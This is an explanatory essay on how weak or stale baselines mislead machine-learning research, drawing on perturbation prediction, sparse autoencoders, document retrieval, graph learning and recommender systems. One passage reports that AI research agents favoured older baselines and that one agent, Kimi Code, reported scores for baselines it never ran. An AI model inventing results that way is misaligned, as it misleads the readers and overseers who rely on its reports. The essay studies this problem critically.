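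*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* extends this check to 13 measures and 14 datasets. It rates each measure by how well it separates a ceiling of this sort from uninformative predictions. Ordinary squared error and correlation of changes from control cells often separated the two poorly. On the measures that separated them well, deep models beat the average, "no change" and linear baselines, and for pairs of genes they sometimes beat the additive baseline too.

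The calibration test is reasonable, because a measure that can't separate a repeat of the experiment from an uninformative average can't be trusted to rank the methods in between. But beating the average is a smaller achievement on a measure designed to give the average no credit, since a model needs only a little correct information about each gene to do it. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, agree that shared changes inflate the average's score, but object that it is unclear what a good baseline would be once researchers measure changes from the average perturbed cell. They also point out that scoring only the genes that responded most leaves out every gene that should have stayed the same, so models aren't penalized for wrongly predicting that those genes change. The whole criticism applies less to the additive baseline, because that baseline uses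 measured effects of the two genes in question.

### The dispute in 2026

Larger datasets have strengthened the case for some foundation models. Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026) compared more than 600 models in *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*. On the dataset of gene pairs from the 2025 comparison, they too saw no clear benefit over simple baselines. On a dataset with about 2,000 perturbations in each of four cell lines, some models clearly outperformed the baselines. In one cell line, the best model closed 77% of the gap between predicting the average and the estimated limit set by experimental error.

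The predictor in that result was nearest-neighbour regression, a simple method that averages the outcomes of the most similar perturbations in the training data. The researchers gave it descriptions of genes from many sources. Descriptions based on existing knowledge of how genes and proteins interact worked best, and those from foundation models of cell profiles worked less well. More elaborate neural networks given the same descriptions did no better than the regression. The result supports using pretrained models as a source of information about genes, but gives no reason to prefer a complex predictor.

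Average scores can also hide differences between easy and hard cases. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* reports that, across nine datasets, simple baselines nearly solve about 40% of cases and do poorly on about 30%. Three deep models, including scGPT and GEARS, did better than the baselines on these hard cases, predicting which genes would respond and in which direction, but not by how much. Part of this advantage comes from sorting cases by baseline performance, because selecting cases where a baseline fails favours almost any other method. The sorting is more useful for showing where simple baselines fail, mainly on perturbations whose effects are unlike the rest of the dataset.

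Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the accuracy of predictions of how cells respond to perturbations. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 datasets using 24 measures. Correlations between whole profiles exceeded 0.95 on most datasets and were highest for perturbations that did little, because those cells still resembled the controls. Correlations between only the changes were higher for strong perturbations. No method consistently generalized to new cell types.

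The 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge, a public contest, showed how competitors respond to the choice of measures. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that more than 300 teams made final submissions and that almost all of the models did worse than the baseline on average error. This carried no extra penalty, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two measures. One of these measures tests whether a predicted effect is closer to the right perturbation than to the others. *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score* (2025) explains that this measure is highly sensitive to the size of the predicted changes, so teams could raise their scores by making all of their predicted changes larger. The winning team said that purely AI-based approaches had not consistently beaten statistical baselines on two of the three measures, and added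 simple averages from the training data to its model. *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025), by the biotechnology company Turbine, reports that its entry, a regression model first described in 1970, came 15th. For the next contest, Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) announced a ranking based on six measures, to make it harder to optimise for the scoring instead of the biology.

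Some of the newest deep models still lose to simple rules. *OCCAM* (2026) presents a model that leads four other trained models in 8 of 12 comparisons, but leads in only 5 when four simple baselines are included. On one stem cell line, the five trained models had average errors between 0.14 and 0.20, while predicting the average control cell gave an error of 0.014. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) found that predictors built on foundation models scored in the same range as simple ones. All of them lost most of their accuracy on perturbations unlike those in the training data.

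The best evidence for deep learning so far is from December 2026. In *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) tested Google DeepMind's new model, CellGemma, in 32 settings covering many kinds of perturbation. On a correlation measure, it recovered 49% of the signal that a perfect model could. Predicting the average recovered 33%, slightly more than the 31% recovered by the best earlier model covering a similar range of perturbations. CellGemma learns to predict how each response departs from the average, so it starts from the baseline that earlier models had failed to beat.

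### Sparse autoencoders against prompts and probes

Research on the inner workings of language models went through a similar dispute in 2025. A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites such a list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad \text{with most } f_i(x) = 0$$

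Here $x$ is the list of activations, $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a direction called a feature, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature in the text. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts in which it is strong, so one feature might stand for bridges and another for legal language. Adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes should steer the text towards that concept.

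Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared this kind of steering with much simpler methods. Prompting means asking the model in words to include the concept. Difference-in-means takes the average activations on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it:

$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{with}} - \bar{x}_{\text{without}}$$

The researchers tested 500 concepts on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score was their harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero. Prompting averaged about 0.89, difference-in-means 0.24 and sparse autoencoders 0.17.

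*AxBench* also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. Difference-in-means had an average AUC of about 0.94, and sparse autoencoders had about 0.70. The autoencoders reached about 0.92 when the feature was chosen using labelled examples instead of its automatic description, so most of the gap came from choosing the wrong features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), selecting features by their effect on the model's output also improved steering results by a factor of two to three. The original comparison therefore underestimated the autoencoders. But anyone who has labelled examples can also compute a difference in means from them, without training an autoencoder.

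Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, examined detection more closely. Their main baseline was the linear probe, a logistic regression that predicts a label from the activations. They used 113 datasets and also tested difficult conditions where an autoencoder's readable features might help, such as few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or test data that differed from the training data. With so many comparisons, autoencoders were bound to win some by luck, so they compared two toolkits, one with only ordinary methods and one that also included probes built on autoencoder features. For each dataset, they picked the best method in each toolkit using validation data separate from the test set. Adding the autoencoders gave no consistent improvement.

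In one experiment, the autoencoders seemed to have an advantage because they could combine information from every word in a text, while the ordinary probe used only the activations at the last word. A simple probe with access to every word achieved similar results, so the apparent advantage came from the restriction on the baseline.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion on a practical task. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of requests not in their training data. Probes that used a single sparse autoencoder feature were noticeably worse, and probes that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of requests but not on new ones. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed about half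 of the gap. The team then made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that these experiments tested the wrong use. Difference-in-means and linear probes need labelled examples, and a prompt needs a description, so somebody must already have the concept in mind. A researcher looking for unexpected patterns has no such examples or description. Losing to a linear probe is therefore strong evidence against using an autoencoder to detect a known concept, but says little about whether it can find new ones. Their argument is convincing, though in making it they give up much of the earlier hope that these features would be a good way to control language models.

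The claim about discovery needs its own baselines, and a natural one is to have a language model read the texts and list the patterns. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) looked for properties of texts that predict an outcome, and compared its autoencoder method with others that rely on language models. On real datasets, the autoencoder method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) reports that autoencoders found larger differences between collections of text than language models did, at between a half and an eighth of the cost. In both papers, the researchers were comparing the baselines with their own method. Discovery is also harder to score than detection, because nobody has a complete list of the patterns a method should find.

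## Finding the strongest existing method

To claim an advance on the field, authors have to beat the best published method, not just simple baselines. They first have to find that method, and the scores are scattered across hundreds of papers that each cover a handful of methods. Papers may also use different names for the same method, or the same name for different versions of it. Two scores on the same dataset may come from different data splits or measures, and then the higher score does not show which method is better.

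### Ten years of gains in document search

Researchers in document search have checked their field's record twice, ten years apart. Both checks concern ad hoc retrieval, in which a program ranks the documents in a fixed collection by how well they answer a query. The data come from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which runs contests between search programs. The organisers supply the documents and queries, and human judges decide which documents are relevant. The teams' scores stay on record, so later researchers can look up the best and median scores.

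The usual measure is average precision:

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{k} P(k)\,\text{rel}(k)$$

Here $R$ is the number of relevant documents, $P(k)$ is the share of the top $k$ results that are relevant, and $\text{rel}(k)$ is 1 if the result in position $k$ is relevant and 0 otherwise. If a query has three relevant documents and a program ranks them first, third and sixth, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3, or about 0.72. The score for a collection is the mean of the average precision over all its queries.

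In *Improvements that don't add up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) went through the papers from the SIGIR (1998 to 2008) and CIKM (2004 to 2008) conferences and recorded the scores for each baseline and each new method. According to a companion paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, the survey found 108 relevant papers, 90 of them mainly about improving search results.

Scores on the older collections showed no upward trend over the decade, even though many of these papers reported significant gains. Baselines were often worse than the median program in the original contest, and only three papers reported a score above the contest's best automatic entry. On the collection from the seventh TREC contest, the free search program Terrier scored 0.248, higher than all but four of the results published after its release in 2005.

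One objection is that the best contest entry is an unfair standard, because one of many entries is bound to do well by luck. Armstrong and colleagues accept that this could happen, but reply that later researchers had up to ten years and the benefit of hindsight, while the contestants had never seen the judgments. The survey was also able to detect progress, since scores did rise from year to year on a different task, finding the key web pages on a topic.

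The survey also shows why nobody had noticed. The papers drew on only 11 base collections, but they dropped or combined queries and documents to make 83 variants. As a result, readers often had no common test on which to compare two papers.

The title of the 2009 paper refers to gains that don't add up when methods are combined. Suppose a basic search program scores 0.22. One team reaches 0.25 by adding related words to each query, and another reaches 0.25 by adding synonyms from a thesaurus. If both additions find the same missing documents, a program that uses both still scores about 0.25 instead of 0.28. Both teams correctly reported a gain of 0.03, but the second gain disappears for anyone who already uses the first method. Testing against the strongest existing method would have revealed this.

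### Neural search and a recantation

In *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019), Yang, Lu and colleagues repeated the check after neural networks had become popular in document search. They searched 11 conferences and journals for every paper from 2005 to 2018 that had used Robust04, a collection of about 500,000 news articles from the 2004 contest. Of the 130 papers they examined, 109 gave a usable average precision, and 18 of those used neural methods. They recorded each paper's best score and best baseline.

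The researchers compared these scores with the median contest entry's score of 0.258 and with the score of RM3, an older method that runs the query once, adds frequent words from the top results to the query, and searches again. They ran RM3 from Anserini, a free toolkit, without tuning it.

| Finding | All 109 papers | 18 neural papers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline below the median contest entry | 33% | 44% |
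| Authors' best score below the median contest entry | 23% | 22% |
| Authors' best score below untuned RM3 | 60% | 67% |

Only six papers beat the best contest entry, which scored 0.333. The highest score, 0.3686, came from a 2009 paper that combined the rankings of several programs. The percentages somewhat overstate the failures, because some of the 109 papers aimed for speed or other goals rather than a high score, though a paper on speed still needs to start with a competent program.

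The same study tested whether neural gains survive on top of a strong baseline. The researchers took five neural ranking models from a public toolkit and mixed each one's score with that of a tuned RM3:

$$\text{score} = \alpha \cdot \text{score}_{\text{neural}} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{score}_{\text{RM3}}$$

They chose the weight $\alpha$ on separate queries. The tuned RM3 scored 0.303 by itself, which beat the best results of 79% of the surveyed papers. Four of the five models made no significant difference, and the fifth, DRMM, raised the score to 0.315. In its original paper, DRMM had raised a weaker baseline from 0.255 to 0.279, so about half the gain remained, although the two set-ups differ. Yang and colleagues concede that the toolkit's versions of the models may be imperfect, and that a few hundred judged queries may be too little training data for most neural models.

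Lin, a co-author of that study, had set off the debate in December 2018 with an essay on weak baselines. A year later Lin published *The neural hype, justified!* in the same newsletter to "publicly recant my heretical beliefs". Lin had changed position because of BERT, a neural network from Google that learns from large amounts of ordinary text before it is trained for a particular task. According to Keyaki (2022), who introduces the essay to Japanese readers, Lin accepted that BERT and similar models had brought large and real improvements to search.

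Lin's own group had produced some of the evidence in *Cross-Domain Modeling of Sentence-Level Evidence for Document Retrieval* (Akkalyoncu Yilmaz, Yang and colleagues, 2019). Most articles in Robust04 exceed BERT's limit of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the group had BERT score each sentence separately and added the best few sentence scores to the article's RM3 score. They trained BERT on web search queries and then on tweets, because the news collection has no judgments for single sentences. The score on Robust04 rose from 0.290 for untuned RM3 to 0.3697.

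That result passed the ten-year-old record by only 0.0011, which could easily be luck. The gain of almost 0.08 over RM3 is much better evidence of a real improvement. It is more than six times the gain DRMM had added to the tuned version, and the researchers also found significant gains on two newer news collections. Google and Microsoft announced in late 2019 that similar models had improved their search engines, as *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) recounts.

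The recantation does not change the survey's figures on weak baselines, and BERT's success supports using strong ones. Before 2019, readers of this literature saw frequent reports of gains but could not tell which were real. Within a year, comparison with a strong baseline distinguished BERT's gains from those of four of the five earlier models.

### Collecting every score in graph learning

Surveys like these take months of reading and soon go out of date. Martin Ritzert used language models to read papers for *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*. By 15 October 2026, they had extracted 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers.

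Ritzert started from a few well-known papers and followed their citations in both directions. A language model discards papers on other subjects based on their titles and abstracts. A second model is given the introduction, the experiments section and the outline of each table, and identifies which table holds results for which dataset. It then extracts the scores and their standard deviations, one dataset at a time, leaving out ablations and unusual test conditions. On ten papers that Ritzert checked by hand, 99.2% of the extracted results were correct, but the system found only 63.9% of the results it should have. Strict rules about which scores are compatible caused most of the omissions.

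The next step compares each printed score with earlier scores for the same method on the same dataset. Small differences may be due to random seeds, so where both papers give a standard deviation, Ritzert uses Welch's t-test:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}$$

Suppose a new paper reports a mean score of 71.0 for a baseline, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and an older paper reported 72.5 for the same baseline, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With four runs each, the difference divided by its standard error is $t$ = 1.5 / 0.39, or about 3.8. This is above the 5% significance threshold of about 2.5, so the new paper's baseline counts as too low. If the older paper had reported 71.5, $t$ would be about 1.3 and the difference would not be significant.

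Ritzert assumes four runs when a paper does not state the number. If only one paper gives a standard deviation, the test is whether the other paper's score lies inside the first paper's 95% confidence interval. If neither paper gives one, any difference counts as significant. This rule is harsh, and about a fifth of recent papers report no standard deviations.

By this test, 67.1% of papers reported at least one score significantly below an earlier score for the same method, but only 16.8% of individual scores were that low. The share of papers is higher because a paper counts if it has just one such score. If each score had an independent 16.8% chance of being too low, a paper with six comparable scores would have a 67% chance of containing at least one. The finding is therefore better read as a common fault in individual scores than as a description of how two-thirds of authors work.

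To measure how much the low scores matter, Ritzert calculates how far the best earlier score would move a baseline towards the state of the art:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{|\text{printed score} - \text{best recorded score for the same method}|}{|\text{printed score} - \text{state of the art}|}$$

If a paper reports 70 for a baseline that scored 76 in another paper, and the best method of any kind scores 80, using the higher score closes 6 of the 10 points, or 60% of the gap. This correction closed at least half the gap in 38.5% of cases, and sometimes all of it. On Peptides-struct, a molecular dataset, the graph convolutional network has the best recorded score. It is one of the simplest graph methods, in which each point in the graph repeatedly averages information from its neighbours. The paper that introduced the dataset reported a much lower score for it, which made newer transformer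 models look like a larger advance than they were.

Low baselines were less common on the datasets of the Open Graph Benchmark, whose maintainers keep a public leaderboard by hand. Ritzert attributes this to how easily authors can look up the best score there. That is plausible, but the comparison cannot prove it, because low baselines were also less common on a newer group of datasets that had had less time to accumulate better scores. A leaderboard can also be incomplete, and the extraction found some recent results that this one lacked.

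The most serious limitation is that two scores under one name may not be comparable. The system treats "GCN", "GCN*" and "GCN (tuned)" as the same graph convolutional network. Some authors keep the name after adding shortcuts between layers or extra information about each point's position, and others use a different data split, so a higher score may come from a different method or an easier test. Ritzert has rules to catch such cases but says that even people find these cases hard to judge. Comparing each score with the highest of many earlier ones also picks up lucky runs, and the analysis does not correct for the number of comparisons. Both problems inflate the 67.1%, while the results that the extraction missed probably lower it, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

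The collection also shows that searching within one family of methods can miss the strongest competitor. Graph transformers lead on 39.1% of the datasets and older message-passing networks on 47.2%, while traditional methods such as random forests still do well on molecules. On Cornell, a small dataset of linked web pages, the best recorded score for a plain neural network, which ignores the links, was higher than every graph method's score in 57.3% of the papers that used the dataset. Some of those papers appeared before that score was published, so they could not have included it.

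### Searching by machine

Most fields have no collection like Ritzert's, so researchers rely on search engines and, increasingly, on AI agents. Ordinary search tools look for papers on the same topic, but an author needs methods to compare against. Two papers can study the same problem without being compared, and authors cite most papers for background, data or tools rather than as baselines.

Bedi, Pandey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Did You Not Compare With That?*, took a first step towards a tool that recommends baselines. Two annotators read 2,075 papers on language processing and marked 4,989 references as baselines. The position of a reference was a weaker clue than the researchers expected. Only 23% of the references in experiment sections were baselines, and about a quarter of the baselines were not cited in those sections at all. Authors often cite a method once in the introduction,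 give it a short name and use only that name in the results. They may also give no reference for a standard technique, or build a baseline from ideas in several papers. A neural classifier trained on these annotations reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.80. It can identify the baselines in a finished paper but cannot yet recommend baselines for a new one.

Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026) mapped such links on a much larger scale in *LINEAGE*. They collected 121,048 papers from 17 AI conferences between 2018 and 2025 and had a language model pick out those that propose a method. Two programs each converted every paper to text. The model listed the baselines in each version, then checked both lists against the paper. The researchers removed links in which the baseline was newer than the paper using it, and broke up very large clusters around a few popular baselines.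 The finished map has 67,502 papers and 164,948 links, each from one paper to a later paper that used its method as a baseline.

*LINEAGE* then tested whether 19 search systems could recover these links. A language model wrote eight queries for each of 10,000 papers, and the correct answers were the papers linked to that paper in the map, about eight on average. The main measure was recall, the share of correct papers that appeared in the first 20 results. Tongyi-DeepResearch, an AI search agent, ranked first with 31.9%, compared with 7.6% for Google Scholar and 7.2% for GPT-5.4 with web search.

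Neither comparison is quite equal. The agent, Google Scholar and GPT-5.4 answered only a sample of 800 queries, while the agent's closest rivals answered all 80,000. One of those rivals is a much simpler system that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and returns the papers with the most similar embeddings. It reached 32.7% on the same 800 queries, so the agent's lead came from the choice of queries. Google Scholar and GPT-5.4 had to search the web, while the leading systems searched only the 121,048 papers in the collection, so their low scores partly reflect a harder task. GPT-5.4 is also no longer OpenAI's newest model.

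The wording of the query mattered more than the choice among the better systems. The table gives average recall in the first 20 results for some wordings.

| Query | Embedding search (%) | Web search engines (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 39.7 | 1.0 |
| Short statement of the problem | 30.3 | 13.4 |
| Title | 29.4 | 8.3 |
| Keywords on the topic | 28.2 | 16.3 |
| Keywords on the technique | 7.4 | 4.0 |

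Keywords describing the technique gave the worst results in embedding search and the second worst in web search engines, where only the full title and abstract did worse. This makes sense, because the strongest competitor often solves the same problem in a completely different way. The systems were also better at finding a paper's own baselines than at finding later papers that used that paper's method as a baseline, which is a problem for anyone who knows an old method and wants to find the newer ones that have beaten it.

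Even a perfect score on *LINEAGE* would not show that a system can find the right baselines. The map records the comparisons authors made, so a system trained to reproduce it would also learn to leave out the methods they usually leave out. Wu and colleagues warn against treating the map as complete or authoritative. It omits journals and preprints, where many recent methods first appear.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all three AI agents it tested tended to compare their methods with older baselines, even when their own related work sections mentioned newer ones. The agents, Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code, each made three attempts at 13 computer science topics. They chose their own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote 117 papers in total. The study gives no rate for the use of older baselines, so this is an observation from reading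 the agents' papers.

The agents knew about the newer methods in those cases, because they had already named them. They also had instructions to read the newest papers first. Older methods may be easier to run, since they are more likely to have working code, and each agent had limited computing power. Human authors also choose baselines based on what software is available. Worse, some of Kimi Code's papers reported scores for baselines that the agent had never run. An agent's list of baselines therefore needs two checks: whether each method in the related work has a row in the table, and whether each score appears in the saved outputs.

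### A search procedure

The following procedure combines what worked in these studies. It takes a few days for a narrow benchmark and longer for a popular one.

1. Write down the exact test before looking at any scores: the dataset and its version, the data split, the measure, and any limits on extra training data. Without this, it is impossible to say which published scores compete with each other.
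2. Look for a leaderboard or the results of the original contest, and check when someone last updated it. The best entry is a minimum standard. In document search it remained one for more than a decade.
3. Search by the problem. Paste the draft abstract into a tool that searches by embedding, and use short topic keywords in a web search engine. Repeat the search with the vocabulary of neighbouring fields.
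4. Take the best method found so far and look through the papers that cite it for any that print it in a results table. If one of them reports a better method, repeat the step from there. Stop when a round turns up nothing better.
5. Add the strongest method from each other family, including standard software with its default settings and the best simple baseline.
6. Enter every score in one sheet, with the conditions that produced it.

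The last step often changes the answer. In this invented example, a researcher has found four scores for one dataset.

| Name in the paper | Year | Data split | Runs | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 2019 | Standard | 10 | 71.2 |
| GCN* | 2022 | Standard | 4 | 73.9 |
| GCN (tuned) | 2024 | Random | 10 | 75.8 |
| New transformer | 2023 | Standard | 5 | 74.1 |

A researcher who searched only for "GCN" might copy 71.2 and conclude that the transformer is almost three points better. Taking the highest number would mean choosing 75.8, which comes from a different split and may reflect an easier test. On the standard split, the transformer leads by 0.2 points, too little to settle which method is stronger, so both belong in the comparison. The researcher should also find out what the 2024 paper changed, since its settings may help on the standard split too.

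Authors should repeat the search shortly before they submit the paper. They can reasonably leave out a method that appeared in the last few weeks, but the paper should give the date of the search and the reason for each exclusion so that readers can judge the omissions.

### Signs of a stale list

A reviewer can spot many outdated baseline lists without repeating the whole search. The quickest check is to compare the related work with the results table, as Zhang and colleagues did with the agents' papers. If the authors describe a recent method as a leading one but leave it out of the table, they knew about it and should have explained the omission. A list is also suspect if it matches that of a paper from several years earlier, with only that paper's own method added.

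Scores can also reveal weak baselines. A reviewer can pick the best-known baseline and look up its score in two or three other papers that use the same data split. If they all report a higher score, the authors probably ran the baseline badly or copied an old result. A baseline is weak, however recent, if it scores below the median entry in the original contest or below free software with default settings. A set of baselines is also weak if its scores have not risen over ten years of claimed progress.

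Age alone is poor evidence that a baseline is no longer competitive. In early 2019, the strongest method on Robust04 dated from 2009, so an author who compared only against neural models from the previous two years would have missed it.

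## Copying a published score or running the baseline again

Researchers can copy a baseline's score from an earlier paper or run the baseline themselves. Copying takes almost no work, and a score from the paper that introduced the method was produced by people who knew the method well and wanted it to succeed. But they may have used a different data split, measure or version of the dataset. Rerunning the baseline lets researchers evaluate every method under the same protocol, but they now benefit if the baseline does badly.

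Some copied scores have both drawbacks because they come from a third paper that used the method as a baseline for its own work. Research on recommender systems, which suggest films, songs or products, shows what happens when such scores circulate for years.

### Old methods on the MovieLens 10M ratings

MovieLens 10M is a collection of ten million film ratings. In the usual test, a model learns from 90% of them and predicts the rest. Its score is the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, so a lower score is better.

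A standard method for this task is matrix factorization, which learns a short list of numbers for each user and each film. It predicts user $u$'s rating of film $i$ as

$$\hat{r}_{ui} = b + b_u + b_i + \sum_f p_{uf}\, q_{if}$$

where $b$ is the average rating, $b_u$ and $b_i$ allow for generous users and popular films, and the sum multiplies the user's numbers by the film's. Suppose the average is 3.5, the user is slightly generous (+0.1) and the film slightly unpopular (−0.2). If the user's numbers are 1.2 and −0.5 and the film's are 0.8 and 0.4, the prediction is 3.5 + 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.96 − 0.20 = 4.16.

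Over about five years, papers reported new methods that clearly beat matrix factorization on this benchmark. In *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) reran the old methods.

| Method | RMSE in earlier papers | RMSE in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization, trained by gradient descent | 0.8256 and 0.803 | 0.7720 |
| Bayesian matrix factorization | 0.8197 | 0.7633 |
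| MRMA (2017), the best new method | 0.7634 | |
| Bayesian version with rating dates | | 0.7587 |
| The same, with the list of films each user rated | | 0.7523 |
| The same, with the list of users who rated each film | | 0.7485 |

The Bayesian version, which averages over many plausible sets of numbers instead of settling on one, had looked like one of the worst methods on the benchmark. In the rerun it matched MRMA, the best new method, and adding techniques known for almost a decade made it much better. The version in the last row improves on MRMA by 0.0149, while the new methods had together gained 0.0181 between 2013 and 2017.

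The last two rows need some caution. The researchers followed the rules of an earlier contest and let these models see which films each user had rated in the test set, though not the ratings themselves. Withholding this information made the scores slightly worse. Plain Bayesian matrix factorization doesn't use it, so the safest reading is that an old method tied with the best new one. The researchers also did not retune the new methods, which they concede might also improve with retuning.

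The published scores contained warning signs. Two methods that differ in name but are essentially the same scored 0.8256 and 0.803, so at least one was poorly set up. One paper reported a standard deviation of only 0.0004 for Bayesian matrix factorization, but the rerun improved the score by 0.0564, about 140 times as much. A standard deviation is a usual safeguard, but it measures only how much a score varies within one set-up, so it could not show that the set-up itself was poor.

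The nine old baseline scores that Rendle and colleagues list come from three papers, each introducing a new method. Five come from a single 2016 paper. The score of 0.8197 appears in two papers from that year by different teams, which suggests copying, although Rendle and colleagues do not trace who took it from whom. Any author who repeats that number gets a 0.0564 lead over Bayesian matrix factorization without contributing anything new.

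### The Netflix Prize

The same methods had a very different history in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. Netflix's program had an RMSE of 0.9514, and the prize went to the first team to reduce that error by 10%, which took about three years. Contestants benefited from any reduction in error, whichever method produced it, so they kept returning to plain matrix factorization.

An influential early version scored 0.93 on the validation ratings, equivalent to about 0.923 on the public leaderboard, whose ratings were slightly easier to predict. Better training and settings later brought the same basic model to 0.8985. That gain of roughly 0.025 was more than twice what the leading entry gained between the 2007 and 2008 progress prizes (from 0.8712 to 0.8616). The methods that did best in the contest were also the best on MovieLens 10M ten years later.

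Rendle and colleagues advise against running as many baselines as possible, because a team working alone will run many of them badly. They prefer comparing new methods with standard-benchmark scores that many people have already tried to improve. This supports copying published scores, but only where people have made that effort. On MovieLens 10M, also a standard benchmark, baseline scores stayed poor for years because nobody had a reason to improve them.

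### Neural recommenders against simple methods

Most recommender research now concerns a different task, choosing a short list of items for each user. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, collected 18 papers that proposed neural networks for this task, all from four leading conferences. They asked the authors for any missing code or data, waited 30 days, and could reproduce seven of the papers.

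They ran those seven with the inventors' code, data and best published settings, and added simple baselines, trying 35 settings for each baseline. Six of the seven often lost to the simple baselines. The table gives one result for each neural method. Hit rate is the share of users whose hidden item appears in the list. Recall and precision also count hidden items. The number after each measure is the length of the list.

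| Neural method | Dataset and measure | Neural score | Best simple or linear method | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMN | CiteULike-a, hit rate at 5 | 0.807 | RP³β | 0.823 |
| MCRec | MovieLens 100K, precision at 10 | 0.308 | ItemKNN | 0.333 |
| CVAE | CiteULike-a, recall at 50 | 0.077 | ItemKNN with item descriptions | 0.184 |
| CDL | CiteULike-a, recall at 50 | 0.054 | Similarity of item descriptions | 0.214 |
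| NeuMF | Pinterest, hit rate at 5 | 0.702 | RP³β | 0.711 |
| SpectralCF | MovieLens 1M, recall at 20 | 0.184 | RP³β | 0.291 |
| Mult-VAE | Netflix, recall at 20 | 0.263 | SLIM | 0.255 |

ItemKNN recommends items similar to those the user has already chosen, and counts two items as similar if the same people chose both. RP³β follows random steps from a user to an item they chose, then to another user who chose it, and then to one of that user's other items. It also lowers the scores of popular items. SLIM is a linear model. On one dataset, Epinions, CMN even performed worse than recommending the same list of most popular items to everyone.

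Some simple methods had looked weak in earlier papers because their authors left out a setting. ItemKNN can measure the similarity of items $i$ and $j$ as

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\text{number of users who chose both}}{\sqrt{n_i n_j} + h}$$

where $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of users who chose each item. Suppose four people chose one film, nine chose another, and three chose both. With $h = 0$ the similarity is 3/6, or 0.5. Two obscure films that share their only viewer score 1/1, a perfect match based on one person. Setting $h = 6$ changes the two similarities to 0.25 and 0.14, which is the more sensible order. The paper that introduced CMN ran ItemKNN without this correction, and the one that introduced NeuMF varied only the number of neighbours.

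The neural methods did win some comparisons. CVAE and CDL did better on some datasets when the list had 100 or more items, although neither paper explained why lists that long would be useful. NeuMF clearly beat the nearest-neighbour methods on MovieLens 1M but lost to SLIM there. Mult-VAE beat the simplest baselines by 10% to 20%, and its advantage over SLIM depended on the measure.

SpectralCF shows how misleading a copied score can be. On the split of MovieLens 1M published with the method, its recall at 20 was 50% higher than the best baseline's. But popular films were far more common in that test set than they would be in a random split. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues made new random splits, as the original paper had described, SpectralCF did slightly worse on this measure than a list of the most popular items. They asked the SpectralCF team about the discrepancy and received no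 explanation. Anyone who compared the published score with results from new random splits would have been comparing different tests, even though the dataset and the described procedure were the same.

A longer study gave much the same result. In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) could reproduce 12 of the 26 papers they examined. Older methods without neural networks outperformed 11 of the 12, and the twelfth clearly beat them on only one dataset. Most of the later neural methods in the sample had been tested against NeuMF or a closely related method, a weak baseline even when run correctly.

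### The case for the defence

Requests for code went unanswered for 10 of the 14 papers that could not be rerun. The most substantial defence of a neural method came later from Balázs Hidasi, who had helped to create GRU4Rec, a 2015 neural network that many later papers use as a baseline. His defence concerned a different task, predicting the next item a visitor to a website will view.

Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *The Effect of Third Party Implementations on Reproducibility*, examined six versions of GRU4Rec that other people had written. One was a different algorithm with the same name. The other five all lacked features of the original, and most had errors. Two, for example, did not properly clear the network's memory between visits. The table shows recall at 20 on RetailRocket, a dataset from an online shop. The official version scored 0.495.

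| Version | As downloaded | After the researchers' repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Torch-GRU4Rec | 0.383 | |
| KerasGRU4Rec | 0.315 | 0.396 |
| Recpack | 0.244 | 0.287 |
| GRU4REC-pytorch | 0.062 | 0.281 |
| GRU4Rec_Tensorflow | 0.044 | 0.339 |

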